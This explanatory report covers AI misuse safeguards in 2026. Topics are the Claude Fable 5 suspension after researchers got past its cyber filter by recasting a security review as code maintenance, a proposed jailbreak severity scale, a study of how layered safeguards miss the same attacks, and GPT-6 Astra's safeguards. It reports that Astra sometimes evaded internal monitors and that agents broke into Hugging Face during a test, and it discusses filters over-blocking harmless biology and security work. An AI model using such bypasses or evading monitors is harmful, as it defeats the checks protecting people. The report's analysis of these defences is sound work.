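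| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In these cases, the authorities approached OpenAI. The transparency page gives no count of OpenAI's own referrals to the police, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI has made more of them since Tumbler Ridge.

The page does give figures for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Reporting cases on that scale is easier when the material itself is illegal and software can match known images, whereas a reviewer who reads a violent message has to judge what its author intends to do.

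European law requires further disclosures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data it accompanies cover moderation actions, complaints and median response times for several services in the EU, including ChatGPT. The median times can mislead because OpenAI calculates each broad category's figure as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory had 10,000 cases and a median of one hour, while two others had ten cases each and medians of 50 and 60 hours. The category's published median would be 50 hours, even though about half of all cases took an hour or less. One piece of content can also count as several actions, for example if OpenAI removes it and closes the account.

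Neither OpenAI's description of its violence reviews nor Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 gives the number of accounts that people reviewed, the share of flags they confirmed, or how long a flag waited for a reviewer. The companies could calculate all three figures from their own case records. Those records don't show harmful accounts that the systems never flagged, or banned users who returned unrecognised. To estimate these, a company could have red-teamers carry out realistic projects from ordinary accounts, open a new account after each ban, and record how long each account lasts.

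## June to August 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the price of wider blocking

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Three days later, after Amazon researchers found a way round those filters, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter. Nobody disputed that the researchers had got past the original filters, but there was disagreement about whether they had obtained anything dangerous, which depends partly on what an attacker could already get from other models.

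### The launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters, was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and infrastructure operators that use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When they detected one, the system notified the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

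Anthropic's earlier biology filters had covered only a narrow set of weapons questions. The company no longer thought this was enough, partly because its new models had outperformed specialised software on a step in designing the virus shells that carry gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could build a more precise filter.

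Anthropic's launch post reports that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false-positive rate. It also hides large differences between users. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 sessions concern biology or chemistry and 90% of them fall back. Another 2,000 concern security and 60% fall back, along with 1% of the remaining 95,000. The total is

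2,700 + 1,200 + 950 = 4,850,

or 4.85%. In this invented example, the company could truthfully report a rate below 5% while biologists lost access to Fable in nine sessions out of ten.

The evidence on security was good but limited. An outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing. Fable complied with none of another outside tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, which used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These tests mainly looked for universal jailbreaks or tried known techniques, whereas the Amazon researchers found something much simpler.

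### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until it can better restrict access to legitimate users |
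| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It includes much of the low-risk class and some of the benign class. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

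A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones normally score above 70. The company sets the threshold at 50, so the filter also blocks requests that score between 50 and 70, most of which are harmless. Someone then finds a way of wording requests that lowers every score by 15. A harmful request that used to score 72 now scores 57, so the filter still blocks it. It would have got through if the threshold had been 70.

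Anthropic calls a technique like this a minor jailbreak. It gets requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, past the filter, but not clearly harmful ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The margin helps little against a technique that makes a harmful request look completely ordinary, because the request's score then falls far below any threshold a company could use without blocking most of its traffic.

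A wide margin also creates more minor jailbreaks, because any way of getting a harmless request past the filter can count as one. With a narrower margin, Fable 5 might have done what the Amazon researchers first asked, leaving them no bypass to report.

The boundary between the two dual-use classes is especially hard to enforce. Searching a program for flaws is high-risk if only Fable could find the flaw and low-risk if other models could too. The request may be identical in both cases, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

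### From a bypass to a suspension

Amazon's report is not public. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and once set up Microsoft's bug bounty programme, and asked for her assessment. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes her description of the tests. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the task as ordinary code maintenance, it complied, and they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs by hand, in several steps. Anthropic says that Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

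On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary and other officials about the findings. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Accounts of the talks before the order differ. Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw it and no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration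 had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Both sides could be partly right if officials discussed the bypass for a day and then set a short deadline.

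### The government's concern and the experts' reply

Officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. If a simple change of wording got past those safeguards in one case, officials could reasonably ask whether it might work in others. The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, according to a Semafor report cited by Financial Express. The report didn't establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed the claim and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

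Amazon's involvement drew suspicion because the company is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider and also sells competing models. But its commercial interests don't make the finding wrong, and Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked. At least five other companies contacted officials before the order, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026).

Many security professionals opposed the order. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led an open letter that had 126 signatures when SC Media covered it in *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories call models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argue that withdrawing these models deprives defenders of a useful tool while attackers can switch to other tools.

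Moussouris argued on more technical grounds that a company can't remove the behaviour Amazon found without making the model worse at repairing flaws, because it has to recognise a flaw to repair it. The developer Simon Willison agreed, saying that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix (Willison (2026)). Moussouris accepted that the bypass was easy (Fortune (2026)), but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

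William Wright, who runs the security firm Closed Door Security, didn't sign the letter but also opposed the ban. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that the government's reaction suggests worries about jailbreaking these models are real, but that cutting off access so abruptly would cause chaos.

The signatories know the field well, and their point about defenders is strong. But they are also potential customers of the model, and Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. They also go further than Anthropic by arguing that these models aren't uniquely good at finding flaws. If that is right, Anthropic has little reason to filter Fable 5 so heavily or to keep Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Anthropic maintained that the model had unique abilities but that this bypass hadn't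 released them.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic tested that defence by giving other models the same code. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker could have got these particular results from other models, and nobody can withdraw the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

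Weaker models found the same flaws, which is a good reason to think that the outputs in Amazon's report did little harm, but a weaker reason to think that the technique was harmless. The comparison Anthropic describes covers only the flaws in the report, so it can't show whether the same wording would have made Fable find flaws that only Fable can find. Testing that would require applying the technique to flaws that GPT-5.5 and Kimi had missed. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how many false findings it produced, and both affect how useful a model is to an attacker.

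The exploit demonstration shows that blocking what a filter was built to block is different from preventing harm. Anthropic's four classes put exploit writing in the high-risk group, which Fable's classifiers should block. The filter failed by that standard, even though the help was worth very little if Haiku 4.5 could provide it too. Anthropic still counted the bypass as minor, because its definition allows a minor jailbreak to unlock some ambiguous behaviour.

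The argument from other models' abilities also becomes less reassuring if every company uses it. Each could treat an output as safe to release because a competitor's model already produces it, and the standard for all of them would fall to that of the least protected model. A new release can change that standard quickly, and AI Central reports that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, released a coding version of K2.7 around the time of the ban. Anthropic's argument didn't depend on Kimi, though, because several older models gave the same results.

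Anthropic also objected to the precedent, writing that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied as a standard, essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is plausible, since the AI Security Institute has found even universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But Anthropic's objection leaves open how serious a bypass must be before the government should step in.

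### What the new filter fixed

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it misses may be too vague to help an attacker.

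The 99% figure therefore applies to one reported technique. It doesn't measure what share of all cyberattack requests the filter blocks, or how well the filter would handle a technique designed to get past the new version. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much they varied. A classifier trained on a known technique should do very well against it, as the company's 2025 repair experiment with old bounty prompts showed.

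Anthropic adds that researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgment to CAISI. That judgment also covered the old safeguards, which the government had considered weak enough to justify the ban. CAISI's opinion is therefore some evidence that the safeguards were strong overall, but it doesn't show what the repair achieved.

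When the new filter blocks the technique, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. The user may therefore get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. The repair reduces risk mainly if the technique could also have unlocked tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do, and Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such ability.

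The drawback was more definite, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic classes as benign. Anthropic hasn't published how much more often. If users made 10 million coding requests a day and the classifier flagged an extra 0.1% of them, 10,000 more requests would go to the weaker model every day. Techzine considered the bypass minor at most and expected the wider blocking to frustrate users, because it now covered fairly clear cases of harmless work.

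### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, there was no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Software security has for nearly two decades used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic proposed an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers using the scale score a jailbreak on four axes.

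| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches or speeds up expert work and could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
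| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it, so a company can't use its discretion to play down a bad result. They might raise it if the company can't repair the weakness soon, for instance, or if an attacker could combine it with another one. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and takes no skill to use.

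Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell. A jailbroken model that finds the flaw today provides zero capability gain, so the scoring ends there. If it had found the flaw before any other tool could, the gain would have been above zero, and reviewers would have gone on to score breadth, ease and discoverability. The floor therefore seems to apply to one assessment at a time. Reviewers can't lower a level at their discretion, but a later assessment can set a lower one because other tools have improved.

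This makes sense for judging how much a particular output helps an attacker, since someone who can run a free scanner gains nothing from a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. But the result can be misleading as a measure of the jailbreak technique. The model may have found Log4Shell because its training data described the flaw, or because the jailbreak unlocked an ability that could also find unknown flaws. The technique is dangerous only in the second case, but the output is the same in both.

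A careful researcher will usually demonstrate a jailbreak on known or planted flaws, because searching other people's software for new ones can cause harm. If weaker tools can find those flaws too, the demonstration may score zero for capability gain, however powerful the technique is. Amazon's researchers were in roughly this position. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero, so the bypass would rate CJS-0 despite being easy to find. An official who believed the technique could unlock more would dispute that score, and the other three axes wouldn't help settle the disagreement.

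Better test material could make the first score more reliable. Testers could plant flaws of increasing difficulty and run the weaker models on them first. A low rating would then be justified for a jailbreak that exposed only the easy flaws, but not for one that exposed the hardest. An evaluator, preferably from outside the company whose model is under review, would have to repeat the comparison whenever a stronger public model appeared.

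Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, calls the four axes "a solid foundation" but says they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Organisations that relied on CVSS scores alone had a similar problem, because the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The newsletter's author would also prefer an independent body, such as the security non-profit OWASP, to run the scale. He helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI, so he isn't neutral, but his concern about companies grading their own failures is fair. Techzine raises a similar concern about Anthropic writing rules for its competitors and notes that OpenAI wasn't on the list of partners.

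### Who bears the cost of false positives

La Opinión's *Expertos en ciberseguridad rechazan la desactivación de Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that many security experts complained that Fable 5 refused practically anything related to cybersecurity, which made it of little use for defence. Resilient Cyber described a milder problem. Its writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier sent his request to Opus 4.8.

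Biology users faced broader restrictions. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. The alternative, it says, was to delay the release by weeks or months. On 7 August, after experts inside and outside the company had commented on the new rules, it introduced the retrained filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work.

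If the new filter is right about what it now allows, roughly six of every seven earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Fable 5 had been available for about 40 days by then, not counting the suspension. The improvement may also have made the filter easier to attack. An attacker has to disguise a request as another subject to get past a filter that blocks nearly all biology, but only has to make it look like harmless biology if the filter allows most everyday biology. Anthropic hasn't published miss rates for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

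The filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and sends them to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to give these researchers access after checking who they are.

The worse the fallback model is than Fable 5 at a task, the more help all these users lose, and the more an attacker loses too. Choosing a better fallback model would help an honest virologist, but it would also give more help to the people the company wants to stop. To help only the honest users, the company has to tell the two groups apart more accurately.

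Anthropic continued to narrow its filters after August. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's, but the drop in blocked requests doesn't confirm this, because a more permissive filter would also block fewer requests, just as a more accurate one would.

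## August to December 2026: do several layers fail independently?

Every filter misses some attacks, so companies use several safeguards together and expect each to stop some of what the others let through. Security engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI and Anthropic protect their most capable models with refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access. Very little harmful output gets past all the layers if they miss different attacks, but a second layer adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. In August 2026, two researchers published measurements for seven small safeguards and found much less benefit from stacking them than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest.

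### How correlation changes the sum

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both filters miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0 means that the first filter's result gives no information about the second's. At 1, which is possible only if the miss rates are equal, the two filters miss exactly the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, the filters in the example jointly miss

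0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055,

or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both filters | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At 0.5, the second filter is still worth having because it nearly halves the amount of harmful output that gets through. But a company that assumed the filters fail independently would underestimate that amount by a factor of more than five.

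Misses can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks are hard and 900 are easy, and each of two filters misses 70 of the hard ones and 30 of the easy ones. Each filter's overall miss rate is 10%. If the filters' misses are independent within each group, about 49 hard attacks and one easy attack get past both. That total of 50 is five times the 10 expected if misses were independent across all 1,000 attacks.

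### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small, freely available model with weak safety training. They used 100 harmful requests from a public collection and four classes of attack. The simplest sent each request unchanged, and the second added the same text to every request. The third used a genetic search to evolve prompts over many rounds, and the fourth used a language model to rewrite the request after reading each answer. The table gives the success rates for the last two.

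| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate language model judges the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several slightly altered copies of the request, and the majority decides whether it refuses | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the guarded model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
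| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks requests with odd-looking tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | A standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the genetic search. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, while the other five safeguards left the attack's success rate within the undefended model's margin of error (69% to 79%).

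Some of those five had done well against simpler attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every request with the fixed text but none of the 100 prompts from the genetic search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of unchanged harmful requests but none of the genetic-search prompts. A company that tested its layers only on simple attacks would have counted several working safeguards, when only one worked against a better attacker.

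The genetic search got past the guard model only 3% of the time, but the rewriting attack got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. Without any safeguard, 78% of the rewriting attempts failed anyway, so the guard was responsible for few of the 81% that Alotaibi and Ahmed say it stopped. The refusal-priming prompt didn't help against the genetic search, but it cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. This is a reasonable argument for using both layers, since each was strong against an attack that the other did little to stop.

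Marking errors could have distorted all these results. The language model used to mark the answers sometimes refused, most often when the attack had succeeded. Counting these refusals as safe answers would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for the undefended model and every safeguard except the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the 240 unmarked answers to a second model, which marked 167 of them as harmful. One of the researchers also read 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the automated verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful. The automated markers had marked only 402 of the same answers as harmful, so even the corrected success rates may be somewhat low.

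### Do the layers miss the same attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap in three ways. They first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 requests got through. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

But when they attacked the undefended model twice with the same method, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this, a difference far smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Adjusting for how easily the undefended model answered each request removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards. So most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, as in the example of hard and easy attacks. A company can't remove this kind of correlation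 just by choosing filters with different designs.

Next, they tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 64% of the prompts but gave almost no protection, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. A high block rate therefore shows only that a layer is active. To find out whether the layer prevents anything, the company has to run the same prompts without it.

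In the most practical test, the researchers attacked the safeguards working together. With the guard model included, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard alone. That difference is too small to show whether the other six layers helped, so the researchers also tested those six without the guard.

| Estimate for six layers on Vicuna | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Strongest layer alone | 65% |
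| All six, assuming independence | about 14% |
| All six, counting only requests that beat every layer separately | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The 14% is the product of the six separate success rates. The 47% estimate allows for the overlap the researchers observed, but it was still too optimistic. The six layers together improved on the best single layer by about seven percentage points, but none of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than the stronger layer in the pair.

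Stacking safeguards greatly increased false positives. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. With all seven layers, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no layer had refused by itself. Some safeguards changed the text or instructions that later ones received, which created new refusals. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, Vicuna with the full stack answered only two.

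McKenzie and colleagues (2026), whom Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. The lesson for defenders is to have red-teamers attack the whole system, because separate test results for each layer can make the system look stronger than it is.

### How much carries over to commercial systems?

The percentages almost certainly don't carry over to Claude or ChatGPT. Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are far smaller. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested single messages, so their stack had no account monitoring. They say the study doesn't establish the same pattern for the largest models or for companies' private safeguards. Their method also works best on weak defences, because when a safeguard blocks nearly everything, too few attacks get through to calculate a useful correlation.

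There is also some evidence that companies can choose layers whose mistakes overlap less. In Anthropic's January 2026 tests, for example, a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers did.

It is harder to dismiss the more general findings that the same requests are hard for everyone's filters and that an attacker who can see one approach fail will look for another. Layers seem most likely to fail on different attacks when they use different information. An output classifier and a probe both respond to the same conversation, so one disguise could defeat both. An account monitor also uses the user's earlier requests, and an identity check doesn't depend on the wording.

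### What OpenAI put around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which the company's policy requires safeguards even for internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards against misuse. OpenAI first trained the model to refuse forbidden requests. For biology, it trained these refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards".

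This is sensible, because two systems that learn from the same examples may share the same gaps. But separate training doesn't make difficult requests easier to recognise. In the experiment on Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the refusal-priming prompt had no training data in common, yet the requests that got past one tended to get past the other.

Astra's filters build on the two-step monitor from 2025. In the first step, topic classifiers look for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI now uses two kinds, an updated version of its older classifiers and a newer type that reads the model's activations. If any classifier flags a text, a reasoning model checks it against the written policy. Suppose each kind missed 4% of relevant text, as the 2025 classifier did on ordinary biology content. Together they would miss 0.16% if their errors were independent, and about 2.1% at a correlation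 of 0.5. Both rates would be an improvement, but only 0.16% would make the topic step a negligible source of leaks.

For higher-risk uses, other activation classifiers monitor for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When they detect one, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it. This limits how much harmful text the user can read before the filter acts, but the system won't pause the answer if the activation classifier misses the signs. OpenAI also switches accounts it considers risky to stricter refusal rules, which cover most dual-use cybersecurity work.

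OpenAI published the results of several tests.

| Test | Safeguards running | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreaks on severe biological requests | Refusal training only | Astra refused 98.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3% |
| Biology test by SecureBio, a non-profit research group | Safeguarded version | Astra refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.2% |
| Red-teaming by four private organisations | Full system, with feedback on blocks | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
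| OpenAI's automated search for new jailbreaks | Full system, with access to the model's reasoning and internal policies | Found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures |

The first comparison overstates Astra's advantage because attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Astra's own score is more convincing because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

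SecureBio's test is more useful for judging the layers together. The safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests in that test, while Astra alone gave safe responses to at least 97% of harmful requests in OpenAI's own biology tests. Adding filters shouldn't make a system refuse fewer harmful requests, so the difference probably comes from the choice of questions and the marking. SecureBio has cautioned that answers the safeguards let through can vary widely in risk, so the remaining 17% isn't a rate of dangerous leaks. The stronger safeguards also blocked more of SecureBio's harmless requests. Astra allowed 95.3% of them, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

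The private testers could see which stage of the system had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't. That should have made weak layers easier to find, so their failure to produce a qualifying jailbreak is good evidence that the system is hard to break. But OpenAI's internal search found new jailbreaks. Its testers had even more information, and the measured part of the search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. A determined outsider might find similar attacks with more work.

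OpenAI added another monitor to catch the model doing things the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data. It reads the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to. A monitor that relies on what the guarded model writes can therefore fail when the model does. In tests on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning were much better at detecting sabotage than those given only its reasoning.

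### Letting verified users past the filters

A filter can't distinguish a professional tester from a criminal if both send the same request, so providers check some users' identities and then loosen the filters for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
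| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may turn applicants away if it can't confirm who they are, or if someone might divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

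A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic had promised this kind of access route in August.

OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters that block defensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse some requests, so Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI also runs an access programme for biology organisations.

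An exemption can have a very large effect. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised the share of exploit-writing tasks that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Defenders need exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. But a criminal with a stolen Daybreak Blue login would get much the same help without a jailbreak, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. It says that under its access programmes it still monitors use and doesn't permit the most dangerous kinds of help.

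Even careful customers create a substantial risk when there are enough of them. Suppose a provider exempts 500 organisations, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of losing a usable login to a thief. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or more than 99%. Limits on users reduce the number of logins someone could steal. Shorter-lived keys reduce how long a stolen one works. If keys expire after seven days and thieves steal them at random times, a stolen key works for three and a half days on average. That is ample time for an automated attack of the kind Anthropic detected in 2025, in which single tasks took hours.

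Anthropic required Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days. It planned to ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login from 15 December 2026. Red Team and Specialized customers already had to disable long-lived keys, run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, so the protection depends partly on their honesty. On Claude's Team plan, approval automatically covers every user, including people who do no security work, which gives a thief more accounts to target.

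An exemption is most dangerous when it weakens or removes several layers for the same customer. Anthropic normally stores the conversations of everyone in its cyber programme so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for Claude Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without storage. Anthropic has verified these customers, and most are probably trustworthy, but a thief who got into one of their accounts would face weaker live filters and leave no stored conversations for Anthropic to search later.

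### Where no filter is running

Published test results apply only to the products and settings tested. On one of Astra's developer interfaces, OpenAI doesn't run the monitor that checks for unrequested actions, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another interface, the monitor can raise an alert about some requests but can't link them into one conversation or pause that conversation automatically.

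Protection also differs between models from the same company. On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the previous generation's safeguards. Sol refused 81.3% of the fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological requests and Luna refused 73.0%, compared with 98.2% for Astra. Sol and Luna are less capable in cybersecurity, but OpenAI still treats both as highly capable in biology. An attacker whose project doesn't need Astra can choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak.

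Internal tests are another gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate filters but wasn't using them in the test. Testers often need to switch filters off to measure what a model can do. SecureBio's tests of Astra's biology knowledge, for example, ran without the production classifiers. Such tests therefore need other protection, such as isolation from the internet. OpenAI has since strengthened that isolation, and it now monitors all internal tool use by Astra models and alerts staff who can stop the work.

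With freely downloadable models such as Kimi K2.7, the person running the model can switch off every safeguard at once.
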